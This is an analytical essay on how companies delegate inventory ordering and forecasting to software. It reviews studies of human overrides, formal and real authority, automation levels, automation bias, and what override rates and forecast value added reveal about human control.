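| Rule | Cuts blocked | Blocked cuts that had led to a stockout | Change in profit from sales | Change in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block cuts smaller than average | 549 | 111 (20%) | +0.60% | +4.10% |
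| Block cuts larger than average | 293 | 43 (15%) | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Block cuts within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The last two columns are percentages of different amounts. The average profit on a unit was 4.14 times the cost of holding it, so under the third rule the extra profit was just over four times the extra cost. Blocking large cuts would also have made money, though less, and blocking small cuts would have lost money. This differs from the advice for forecasts, where small changes tend to be the wasteful ones.

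Of the 714 cuts that the third rule would have allowed, 14% led to a stockout, compared with 40% of the 128 it would have blocked. A recent stockout is therefore a useful warning sign. But 77 of the 128 cuts did not lead to a stockout, so blocking them would only have added perishable stock. Some employees may have had good reasons to order less than the software proposed, such as knowing that a shelf had emptied because one customer bought six meals for a party. The study had no record of what employees were thinking, so it can show that they behaved as censorship bias predicts, but not that the bias caused any particular cut. The researchers suggest that a warning might be enough, which would let an employee who knows about the party go ahead with the cut.

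The profit figures are also estimates, since the extra sales never happened. They leave out customers who would have bought a similar product instead, which overstates the harm from a stockout, and customers who stop coming to the store, which understates it.

### Keeping parts that the software wanted to drop

A company can find out what effect a rejected proposal would have had by following it in some places and not in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* reports such a test at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software recommended removing underperforming products from stores, but merchants could keep them. The merchants rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account from George Mason University, where one of the two researchers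 works.

For 12 months, the retailer ignored the merchants' overrides in a random selection of stores and followed them in others. Because the selection was random, the researchers could attribute the difference in profit to the overrides. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The result depended on how long a part had been on the market. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for new products with growing sales, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. If, for illustration, new products would have earned 10% of profit under the software alone, the overrides must have reduced profit on the other products by about 9% to produce the overall loss of 5.77%. Allowing overrides only on new products would then have made total profit 2.3% higher than with the software alone. A company would miss that gain if it banned all overrides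 because their average effect was negative.

The researchers attribute this to merchants hearing about new parts before the retailer has much sales data. While a car is under warranty, dealers supply its replacement parts and buy them directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know early which parts are selling. In interviews, merchants confirmed that they often discuss this with suppliers. For a part that has been on sale for years, the software has the full sales history and local car registrations, so talking to a supplier is less likely to add anything.

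The merchants in this experiment decided whether a store should stock a product, not how much to order. Stock in this industry turns over only about once a year, so 12 months is a short time to judge a slow-selling part. The researchers could randomise stores but not product age, and new parts may differ from old ones in other ways that make the merchants' judgment more valuable.

In Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's experiment, by contrast, merchants raised profit by changing the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. The two results fit the idea that people help when they give software information and do harm when they overrule its decision, but they can't confirm it because the experiments involved different decisions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a field experiment to study another kind of override, managers' changes to prices at the online retailer Zalando.

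### Giving algorithms the final say

Alibaba's buyers used to receive recommendations from algorithms that they could ignore. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer system whose orders were final, and reports that it kept out-of-stock rates and stock levels lower than human buyers did. Three of the four researchers worked at Alibaba.

Chicago Booth, the fourth researcher's business school, reports in *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* that testing began in April 2020 at a supermarket chain that Alibaba owns. It continued from August 2020 to November 2021 at Tmall Mart, one of Alibaba's online stores. The algorithms were best suited to ordering slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes, which let buyers concentrate on fast-moving goods, such as toilet paper. People still had to order products with frequent promotions and price changes, because this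 required coordination with marketing.

Before the change, a single buyer might have managed thousands of products, many of which rarely sold. The number of products per buyer then fell by 70%. The algorithms may therefore have succeeded with slow-moving goods more because buyers had little time for them than because buyers judged poorly. The researchers estimated that, for goods with daily sales of $10 million, one algorithm could add $19 million a year to the company's earnings (about 0.5% of annual sales) and a more advanced one $31 million (about 0.85%).

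The advanced algorithm accounted for how suppliers respond to an order. This mattered during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when human buyers placed larger orders but their products sold out more often. Linwei Xin, the researcher from Chicago, gives an example in which doubling an order increases the delivery time by 30% and reduces the share of the order that arrives by 20%. Suppose a product sells 20 units a day, and the usual order of 140 arrives after a week, just as the old stock runs out. If a worried buyer orders 280 instead, the supplier delivers 224 after about nine days. The larger order therefore leaves the product out of stock for two days and then overstocked by 84 units.

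The Alibaba comparison tested who should have the final say over a group of products. It did not separate out the orders where a buyer departed from the algorithm's recommendation, so it can't show how often those departures were mistakes. Some of the buyers' orders may have been close to what the algorithm recommended.

DeepStock, the later system, learns by trying out ordering policies on past data and keeping those that score well. Such software may make obvious mistakes if it can choose any quantity, such as ordering a lot when the warehouse is already full. The developers therefore had it choose a target stock level and order only enough to reach it, as the wholesaler's order-up-to rule does. DeepStock uses one model for both fast and slow sellers, whereas Alibaba's earlier learning system needed separate models for different product groups.

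| Period | Products | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after the change | Stockout rate down by 0.83%, turnover time down by 9.53 days |
| April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the previous algorithms | Turnover time down by 1 day (imported) and 2 days (domestic), no clear change in stockouts |
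| July–August 2025 | Imported products | Same months of 2024 | Turnover time down by 20% |

The first result may look the most impressive partly because Alibaba deliberately chose products with serious problems and plenty of room for improvement. Some had probably just had a few bad months and would have recovered anyway. Comparing them with the other 90% of products doesn't remove this effect, because those products didn't start with the same problems. The third comparison does not account for anything else that changed between the two years.

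The April 2025 result is more informative because it covers most of the range, although the old algorithms' orders were simulated rather than actually placed. Alibaba estimated that the reduction in stock was worth 350 million RMB, or 7% of an assumed average inventory of 5 billion RMB, and would save 13.3 million RMB a year in capital costs. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, converts these figures to about $50 million and $1.8 million.

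In that rollout, turnover time fell by 4.04 days for the fastest-selling domestic products and by only 0.64 days for the slowest. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that algorithms were best suited to slow-moving goods, because the earlier tests compared algorithms with human buyers, while this one compared a new algorithm with older ones. DeepStock appears to order fast-selling products better than its predecessors, but the rollout doesn't show that it is better than an experienced buyer. By October 2025 it managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba sells from its own stock on Tmall, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. That figure doesn't show how often people change its orders.

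### Telling a correction from a mistake

The supermarket study uses a distinction from Sun and colleagues' study of warehouse work. Some people depart from a proposal because they have information the software lacks, and others because they don't understand the proposal. The behavior of the managers who moved deliveries suggests a third reason. A planner can have the same information as the software and understand its proposal, but change it to account for a cost the software leaves out.

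A company can test this explanation by adding the cost to the software. If the manager moves Friday's cases to Tuesday to avoid £72 of overtime, software that includes overtime should also schedule them for Tuesday. If it still schedules them for Friday, either the overtime costs less than the manager thought or he had another reason. The company should measure the cost before adding it, because a planner can defend almost any order by citing customer goodwill or good relations with a supplier.

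The cost also has to be one that the company bears. Suppose a store manager's bonus depends on reducing waste but not on avoiding missed sales. In the ready-meal example, he would order too few meals even if he knew demand exactly, say 10 when 14 customers are coming. This would harm the company as much as censorship bias does, but explaining lost sales to him wouldn't help, and the company would have to change the bonus.

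If planners override orders because they know something the software doesn't, the overrides should help most where the software has little data, as they did with new car parts. Mistaken overrides are more likely to follow events that give planners no new information about demand. For example, an empty shelf shows that demand was at least as high as sales, which is no reason to expect lower demand next time.

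One override can contain both a correction and a mistake. A manager might move Friday's delivery to Tuesday to avoid overtime, but also cut the quantity because the product sold out last week. Accepting the whole change risks another stockout, while rejecting it means paying for the overtime. The company could avoid both by recording the date and quantity as separate overrides, then accepting the new date and questioning the cut.

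## What it means to delegate a planning decision

Whether a company has delegated its ordering to an algorithm depends on whether employees review the proposed orders, as well as on whether they are allowed to change them. Employees at the European supermarket chain could change any order the software proposed, while the orders from Alibaba's newer system were final. But an employee who confirms every order without reading it has no more control over the stock than a buyer who isn't allowed to change the order.

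### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a manager and a subordinate choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects would yield, and succeeds with some probability. They sometimes prefer different projects, for instance because one would do more for the subordinate's career.

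A manager with formal authority picks the project she likes best if she learns the facts. If she doesn't learn them, she could easily pick a project that does serious damage, so she does better to approve whatever her subordinate proposes, as long as his interests are close enough to hers. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority.

The more often the manager investigates, the less reason her subordinate has to do so, because her choice prevails whenever she is informed. Suppose they prefer the same project 80% of the time, and his favourite is worthless to her the rest of the time. If she never investigates and he always learns the facts, she gets her best project in 80% of cases. Now suppose she learns the facts half the time and, as a result, he also learns them only half the time. She gets her best project in the 50% of cases where she is informed, plus 80%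 of the 25% where only he is, for a total of 70%, which is worse than if she had never investigated. Investigating almost every time would beat 80%, but she may not have the time. The central trade-off in the model is that leaving the subordinate alone encourages his initiative but reduces the manager's control.

Part of this trade-off disappears when the subordinate is software. An order-up-to rule calculates 87 drums whether or not anyone is likely to overrule it. The people who maintain the software may still lose interest, since an analyst has little reason to clean the sales history if planners rewrite every forecast. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests treating both the person and the machine as strategic actors, and that an agent's beliefs about what the human knows could matter. This approach might suit an AI agent that chooses what to tell its supervisor, but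 a simple replenishment rule has no such beliefs.

The point about information applies to any software. A planner who doesn't know whether 87 drums is a good order has the same reason as the uninformed manager to approve it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the right to sign off.

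Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. One is overload, as with the British retailer's forecasters, who had about 22 seconds for each forecast. Another is urgency, since a buyer with ten minutes until the supplier's deadline can't investigate much. Sharing responsibility can have the same effect. If four departments would split the benefit of catching a bad forecast equally, each has less reason to look for one, although four people may still catch more than one person would.

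Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" only for the transfer of formal authority. For planning software, a broader meaning is more useful: a company delegates a class of decisions to the extent that effective control over them passes from people to an algorithm.

### Which parts of the work the software does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which of four functions to automate and how far. A company can set each function at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

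| Function | Work for the detergent drum | Who does it at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Recording sales and stock, hearing about promotions | Software records sales and stock, a planner hears about promotions |
| Analysing information | Forecasting demand of 100 drums a week | Software, unless a planner changes the forecast |
| Choosing an action | Setting the order at 87 drums | Software proposes, a buyer can change it |
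| Carrying it out | Sending the order to the supplier | Software |

Overriding a forecast changes the analysis, while overriding an order changes the choice of action. If the wholesaler stopped buyers from changing orders but still let planners change forecasts, it would further automate the third function, choosing an action, and leave the second, analysis, as it was.

The level of automation matters as much as which functions are automated. Software might send an order only after the buyer approves it, or send it at 5 p.m. unless he objects. He can stop the order either way, but if he is off sick, the wholesaler gets no detergent under the first arrangement, while under the second the order goes out unchecked.

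These levels describe how a company has set up its software, which may be a poor guide to how people use it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Four ways to measure control

A company can get closer to what people do by measuring four things separately for one class of decisions, such as its weekly orders.

The simplest form of control is the right to change a decision. The company can measure the share of orders that a named person may alter or cancel before they reach the supplier. It can get most of this information from the permissions in its ordering system.

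It can also measure the review share, but has to decide what counts as examining an order. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research rather than stock, treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. A planner who sees only "87 drums" and an approval button doesn't meet this standard. She would need at least the sales history, the stock figures and the promotions calendar.

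Counting approvals is easier, but can go badly wrong. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a score for AI agents in supply chains:

autonomy score = w₁ × share of tasks the agent created itself + w₂ × (1 − share of tasks on which it consulted someone)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose they are equal and an agent created 70% of its tasks itself. It scores 0.75 if it consults someone on 20% of tasks and 0.45 if it consults someone on 80%. The researchers tested the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which four companies in a supply chain order stock from one another. The "user" the agents consulted was a function that always approved, which kept the answers the same in every run. An agent could therefore lower its autonomy score by asking more questions, even though nobody examined them.

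Higher scores were associated with lower costs at the distributor and higher costs at the retailer. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that companies close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight. The experiment can't support that suggestion because it included no human judgment. It can only show that costs differed between agents with different instructions about consulting the user.

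The third thing to measure is influence, or how far a person's involvement changes the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a formula based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. In its simplest form, the formula is

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

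where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the software's output, Y, is known. Suppose the software recommends ordering the drum in half of all weeks, at random. If the buyer always follows the recommendation, it completely determines the outcome and his share is zero. If he ignores it and tosses a coin, his share is 100%. If he reverses it at random in one week out of ten, his share is 47%, because even occasional reversals leave considerable uncertainty about what he will do.

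The formula measures how much of the outcome the software leaves undetermined, not the quality of the person's contribution. Douer and Meyer point out that a person can have the authority to override every decision and still have little effect on outcomes. Their *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying ability. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual contributions, except when people were poor at the task and had a far better system. Those people relied on the system too little, so they contributed more than they should have.

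A company can also measure a person's influence in drums or pounds, by comparing what it ordered with what it would have ordered without their contribution. This distinguishes a change of one drum from a change of a hundred.

Finally, a company can measure whether its staff could take the task back if the software failed, for example by estimating the share of orders they could place to an acceptable standard before the suppliers' deadlines. If the wholesaler has 1,000 order lines a week and its only planner needs ten minutes to work out each one by hand, she can do 240 in a 40-hour week, or 24%. She could work faster by repeating last week's orders, so the company also has to decide how much worse than usual an order can be and still be acceptable.

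### Five cases

A planner who checks every order carefully and agrees with all of them has had no influence on the orders so far, even though she has the right to change them and uses her judgment on each one. She might still prevent a disaster next month. Douer and Meyer's formula averages over every situation the system could face, so in theory it would count that intervention, but a company that has never had such a failure has no data to estimate the intervention's effect.

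A second planner approves everything without reading it. She has the same right to intervene as the first, but no real authority. Her behaviour may be sensible. If checking an order costs £2.50 of her time and prevents a £50 mistake once in 50 orders, each check saves £1 on average, which is less than it costs. The company has still delegated these decisions to the software, even if its procedures require human approval.

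At a third company, nobody approves orders, but managers set the service levels and can stop the system. This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in later at a high cost. If stopping the system costs £5,000, it is worth doing to prevent a £50,000 mistake but not a £500 one. The managers also have considerable influence through the service level. Raising it from 95% to 99% increased the order for the drum from 87 to 111. Douer and Meyer's formula would leave out this influence if the service level counted as part of the software, because the software's output would then completely determine each order.

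The managers' ability to stop the system doesn't mean they can replace it. Someone still has to order the detergent.

The fourth case is a planner who adds 1% to every forecast for no reason. She changes the drum's forecast from 100 to 101 in each of the three weeks, which raises the first order from 87 to 90. If she keeps doing this and the baseline stays at 100, later orders replace what customers buy, so the lasting effect is three extra drums in the warehouse. Her share under the entropy formula is zero, because anyone who knows the baseline can work out her forecast exactly.

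If she instead tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1%, her share becomes positive. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be any of eight values: 100, 200, and so on up to 800. There are then 16 equally likely final forecasts, with an entropy of 4 bits, and her coin toss accounts for 1 of those bits. By the formula, her share of the outcome is 25%, even though she changes each forecast by only 1%. For planning, the number of drums by which she changes the forecast is a better measure of her influence.

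The last company keeps the right to override every order, but none of its staff can plan without the software. They may still review its proposals and improve some, since adjusting an order of 87 drums is easier than working one out from scratch. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Planners who spend years adjusting proposals get little practice at producing them, and the company may not notice the problem until the software goes down.

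| Case | Right to change orders | Examines orders | Influence on the result | Could take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner checks everything and agrees | Yes | Yes | None so far | Probably |
| Planner approves everything unread | Yes | No | None | Unknown |
| Managers set service levels and can stop the system | Not individual orders | No | Large, through settings | Unknown |
| Planner adds 1% to every forecast | Yes | Not necessarily | Very small | Unknown |
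| Staff cannot plan without the software | Yes | Possibly | Possibly large | No |

A company can hand over control in one respect while keeping it in another. The third company has delegated the most if we measure delegation by the right to change orders, but less than the company whose planner approves everything unread if we measure it by influence. Combining the four measures into one score wouldn't settle which company has delegated the most, because the ranking would depend on the weights.

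Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but warn that subordinates may not propose projects they expect to be rejected. The count can be low even without this self-censorship. In the earlier example, the manager's own choice prevailed half the time, but she overruled her subordinate in only 5% of cases, because both were informed in 25% of cases and disagreed in a fifth of those.

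Override data can in principle measure part of one of the four dimensions, the influence people have by changing forecasts and orders, if the company keeps the original figures. The data also confirm that someone was able to make each recorded change, but when no change is recorded, someone may still have been able to make one. They can't measure examination, because a planner who checks every figure and changes none leaves the same record as one who approves everything unread. They also can't show whether people could plan without the software, because an override always starts from a figure the software supplied.

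## Whether override statistics reveal delegation

Suppose a director at the detergent wholesaler reads that planners changed 4% of last week's order lines and concludes that the software decided the other 96%. Her conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The log records every way in which people influence an order.
2. If nobody changed an order, the software decided it.
3. If somebody changed an order, that person decided it.
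4. Every order counts the same.

If all four are true, the override rate is the share of decisions that people make, and the company has delegated the rest. If some are false, the rate can mislead in either direction. Missing people's influence in the log makes the company look more automated than it is, and so does crediting the software with an order that a planner checked carefully. Crediting planners with every trivial change makes the company look less automated. These errors could cancel out, but the director can't tell from the 4% whether they do.

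### Influence that never reaches the log

Raising the service level from 95% to 99% increased the order for the drum from 87 to 111 without an override. Planners can also raise orders less formally without logging an override. A planner could export the week's forecasts to a spreadsheet, raise 200 of them and load the file back into the system. If the system stored the imported figures as the new baseline, the log would contain no overrides. She could also record the supplier's lead time as three weeks instead of two, which would raise the drum order to 196 and look to an auditor like a correction to supplier data.

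Software can also learn from past overrides. Suppose planners have added 20 drums in every promotion week for three years, and the company trains a new model on the orders they placed. In the next promotion week, the model proposes 107 drums, including the extra 20, and the planner leaves the order alone. The override rate for promotion weeks falls from 100% to zero, but the supplier receives the same order.

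Mistakes that people overlook can enter the training data in the same way. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that when people accept flawed AI suggestions, the errors become part of the next generation of models. If a planner approves an order for 870 drums that should have been for 87, the next model may treat 870 as a correct example.

The director could reply that planners' past influence on the model doesn't give them control over it now. If the next promotion offers half the usual discount, the model may still add 20 drums, and the planners whose orders it learned from may no longer be checking. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, takes a similar view of software that scores job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, designing and configuring the software doesn't count as meaningful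 involvement in its recommendations, because that work happens long before anyone decides about a real candidate.

The gap between a manager's decision and its effect is shorter in ordering. A manager who raises the service level on Monday affects the orders that go out on Friday, and can lower it again if the warehouse fills up. But she sets it for hundreds of products at once and doesn't decide the order for each product.

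The director can therefore defend a narrower claim, that the company has delegated individual orders within limits that people set. The log would have to include imported spreadsheets and changes to supplier data to support even that claim.

### Orders that nobody changed

A planner who checks a proposal for 87 drums against the promotions calendar and accepts it has made a decision, even though she records no override.

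*Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments that gave managers information about how well an ordering algorithm had performed. It found that the information improved the managers' orders, and that negative information helped more than positive. It identified two mechanisms, compliance with the algorithm and deliberation about the order, and either could lead a manager to leave a proposal unchanged.

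A planner may have less control than it seems even when she checks each proposal carefully before agreeing to it. Suppose she would accept any order between 70 and 110 drums, and the software's proposals fall within that range in 19 weeks out of 20. Her check prevents absurd orders, but in those 19 weeks the software determines the quantity, because she would have accepted any other figure in the range.

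The same ambiguity arises in data protection law. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's position at the time that decisions might count as solely automated in law if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement was a warning sign that became a problem when there was no evidence of such an assessment.

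The ICO's recruitment report describes a hiring manager who concentrates on applicants the software marks green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person made each one. Most employers it dealt with believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that in practice the tools were making them. The rules on automated decisions protect people, so they don't cover an order for detergent. But a planner could work the same way, studying the 50 largest orders and clicking through the rest, and her company might sincerely describe all its orders as human decisions.

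### How people treat advice they could correct

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in settings such as aviation, this bias has led people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. The second mistake matters for exception rules because a planner who trusts the rule has little reason to open an order it didn't flag, even if she is allowed to change it.

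Beck and colleagues tested how people handle suggestions they can correct. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to accept or reject it. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables. Four of these came with a wrong figure, so a perfect reviewer would have rejected 57% of the scored suggestions.

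Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group made fewer corrections. They missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer figures that were right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The paper's abstract presents the result as a loss of engagement, but the extra work reduced the number of corrections without reducing accuracy. This matters for override statistics because a company that starts requiring planners to type a reason for every override might see its override rate fall simply because overriding takes more work.

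Detection rates also varied with the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of misprints and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the emissions reporting rules to spot. If planners behave similarly, they will notice an order for 870 drums more readily than a forecast that counts the same promotion twice. Most of their overrides could then be easy corrections, while the software's subtler mistakes go through.

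Among participants who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, the more sceptical rejected more correct figures but missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. A company that replaced a sceptical planner with an enthusiastic one could therefore see fewer overrides even if its software and procedures stayed the same. Offering a 75p bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, though the amount may have been too small. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, so time spent was a poor guide to accuracy.

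These workers had no stake in the emissions figures, and the suggestions they reviewed were wrong far more often than those of a usable ordering system would be. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four negative studies involved experts doing tasks that fitted their work. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find the bias among experts on realistic tasks. The survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

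Professional planners may therefore check proposals more carefully than online workers do, which counts against the director's assumption that the software decided every unchanged order. But careful checking takes time, and the British retailer's forecasters had about 22 seconds per forecast, less than half the 48 seconds that the experiment's participants averaged on each of the later tables.

### Orders that somebody changed

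The director also assumes that planners decided the orders they changed, but some overrides involve little decision-making. Past overrides predict new ones, some tiny changes seem meant only to show that the forecaster was working, and salespeople at Tempur-Pedic changed forecasts because the process required it.

Making changes can also give people an exaggerated sense of control. Fildes and Goodwin cite psychological research on this "illusion of control", which tends to arise when an activity takes skill and effort. Forecasters who work hard on their adjustments may start to think they can predict random movements in sales, and so adjust even more. If a company asked its planners how much control they had, those who made the most overrides might overestimate it the most.

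Even if the habit is her own, the planner exercises no judgment on any particular order. She influences the quantity only in the way that the planner who adds 1% to every forecast does. An analyst could build the habit into the software, and the orders would stay the same while she was on holiday.

An order that a planner has changed can also still be mostly the software's. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. This constant weighting increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

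Suppose a planner at the wholesaler gives equal weight to the software's forecast and her own. In an ordinary week, she has a vague feeling that the software's forecast is too low. In another week, she knows that a hotel has closed and demand will be 85.

| Week | Software's forecast | Planner's estimate | Average of the two | Forecast if she changes it only when she has information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
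| Ordinary | 100 | 110 | 105 | 100 |
| Hotel has closed | 100 | 85 | 92.5 | 85 |

By averaging, she overrides both forecasts but moves only halfway to the right answer in the week when she has private information. If she changed the forecast only when she had such information, her override rate would fall from 100% to 50%, and she would have more influence over the forecast she could improve. In a later experiment in the same paper, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information cut prediction error by 34%.

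### Three ways to reach 5%

The problems with unchanged and changed orders can be put into one formula. Let r be the review share, p the share of examined orders that the planner changes, and c the share of unexamined orders that she changes anyway, for example out of habit or in a bulk edit. Then

override rate = r × p + (1 − r) × c

The first part counts the changes planners make after an examination, and the second counts those they make without one. Three very different planners can all have an override rate of 5%.

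| | Examines everything | Examines a tenth | Examines nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review share, r | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Examined orders changed, p | 5% | 50% | – |
| Unexamined orders changed, c | – | 0% | 5% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of unchanged orders that she examined | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of changed orders that she examined | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The director counts every unchanged order as the software's decision and every changed order as the planner's. This is fairly accurate for the planner who examines a tenth of the orders. It is badly wrong for the one who examines everything, because it credits the software with the 95% of orders she checked and approved. It also overstates the control of the planner who examines nothing, because that planner changes orders without reviewing them.

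One override rate cannot determine three unknowns. If planners never change an order without examining it, c is zero, and an override rate of 5% means they examined between 5% and 100% of orders. If they sometimes change orders without examining them, the 5% minimum no longer holds. A high rate doesn't show that planners examined the orders either, since a planner could produce the food manufacturer's 91% with a bulk edit.

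How much a manager can learn from a long run without overrides depends on how often the software makes a mistake that a careful planner would correct. Suppose a planner would change 5% of orders if she checked them all carefully. If the mistakes occur independently, the chance that she would check 100 orders and change none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A manager who saw no overrides in 100 orders would then have good reason to doubt that she was checking them. If she would change only one order in 1,000, the chance would be about 90%, and the absence of overrides would be almost no evidence that she wasn't checking.

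The two causes of a low override rate become harder to tell apart as software improves, because they can reinforce each other. A planner who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking, so a fall in p can lead to a fall in r.

### When one order outweighs thousands

Even a perfect record of who decided each order wouldn't justify counting every order equally. Suppose the wholesaler places 10,000 orders a year. The software decides 9,999 of them, worth £100 each, and the managing director decides the last one, a £1 million purchase of own-brand detergent. People decided only 0.01% of the orders but about half of the spending.

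Weighting orders by value solves this example but fails in others. A £40 pump seal may matter more than a £4,000 pallet of detergent if a hospital laundry can't run without the seal. Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. If the wholesaler orders 20 drums too many, it will order 20 fewer next week, but it can't correct an excessive final order for a product it is about to stop selling.

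The director could restrict her claim to a class of similar decisions, such as weekly orders under £500 for established cleaning products. Counting orders equally is reasonable within such a class. But the result would apply only to that class, and a company could delegate nearly all of those decisions while people still decided on every important purchase.

A company could also weight each order by the harm a bad decision would do. That would be closer to what the director cares about, but someone would have to estimate the harm, and the results would depend heavily on how they treated rare disasters.

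### Forecast value added as evidence of control

A non-zero forecast value added (FVA) for overrides shows that somebody changed the forecast. Its sign shows only whether the changes helped, so a positive FVA is no stronger evidence of planners' influence than a negative one.

The merchants at the car-parts retailer rejected more than half of the software's recommendations to drop products, and lowered profit overall. They clearly had control, but on average they used it badly. A different planner could ignore the software, work out every forecast herself and end up with the same average error as the software. Her FVA would be zero, as it would be if she had accepted all of the software's forecasts unchanged.

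FVA also depends on the software's accuracy. If the company bought more accurate software and the planner made the same final forecasts, her FVA would drop, even though she would control the forecasts as much as before.

An exception rule can make FVA rise while people become less involved. In the wholesaler's 1,000-line example, the planner changed 100 lines before the company introduced its rule and 40 afterwards. Suppose she changes each line by changing the one forecast it depends on. Suppose also that the 60 changes the rule eliminated were routine and each added 2 units of error, while the 40 that remain are hard cases and each remove 5 units.

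| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed | 100 | 40 |
| Error removed in hard cases | 200 units | 200 units |
| Error added in routine cases | 120 units | 0 |
| Total value added | 80 units | 200 units |
| Value added per change | 0.8 units | 5 units |

Value added per change has risen more than sixfold, even though the planner makes 60% fewer changes and sees a tenth as many lines. Anyone who used FVA to measure human control would conclude that the planner's control had grown.

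The rule is still a good one in this example, because the total also improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly found that the best policy for fact-checking automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's prediction added negligible benefit. Results can therefore improve while human involvement falls.

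Value added per change can rise even when the rule makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose the 60 routine changes had each removed 1 unit of error instead of adding 2. Before the rule, the planner would have removed 260 units, or 2.6 per change. After it, she would have removed 200 units, or 5 per change. Her average would have almost doubled because the rule stopped her from making 60 small improvements.

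### Losing the right to intervene

FVA can also cause delegation. If overrides make forecasts worse, managers have an argument for taking away planners' right to make them.

Gilliland writes that a company can rightly question whether a step in the forecasting process should exist if it makes the forecast worse or if its effect is inconclusive. This puts the burden of proof on the planners. In the earlier example with a year of data, overrides had an average FVA of −2 points, with an interval from −4.8 to +0.8. Under Gilliland's standard, the company could question whether to keep them. If it instead had to show that overrides did harm before removing them, it would keep them on the same data.

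Gilliland and Doherty disagree about how a company should respond when a forecasting process performs poorly. When a consensus forecast did worse in 11 of 13 weeks, Gilliland advised telling management and investigating why, including by looking at the political agendas of the people in the meeting. Management could then fix or eliminate the process. Doherty argues that such a result should make the company stop immediately. He thinks FVA is useful as a one-off demonstration for overconfident planners, after which the company should spend its money on improving a model and let it run in the background.

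A company that eliminates overrides also loses the evidence that might justify bringing them back, because it has no new overrides whose effect it could measure. If a competitor later collapses and planners hear from customers who want to switch suppliers, the company's records won't show how much the planners could have improved the forecast.

Average error may also be the wrong basis for the decision. Suppose a planner adds 2 drums of error in each of 51 weeks. In the remaining week, she learns about a large new customer and corrects a forecast that would have been 80 drums too low. Over the year, she has added 102 drums of error and removed 80, so her FVA is negative. The wholesaler's safety stock of 57 drums can absorb an error of 2, but a shortfall of 80 could leave customers without detergent. Removing her right to intervene would improve average accuracy but could cost the company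 money.

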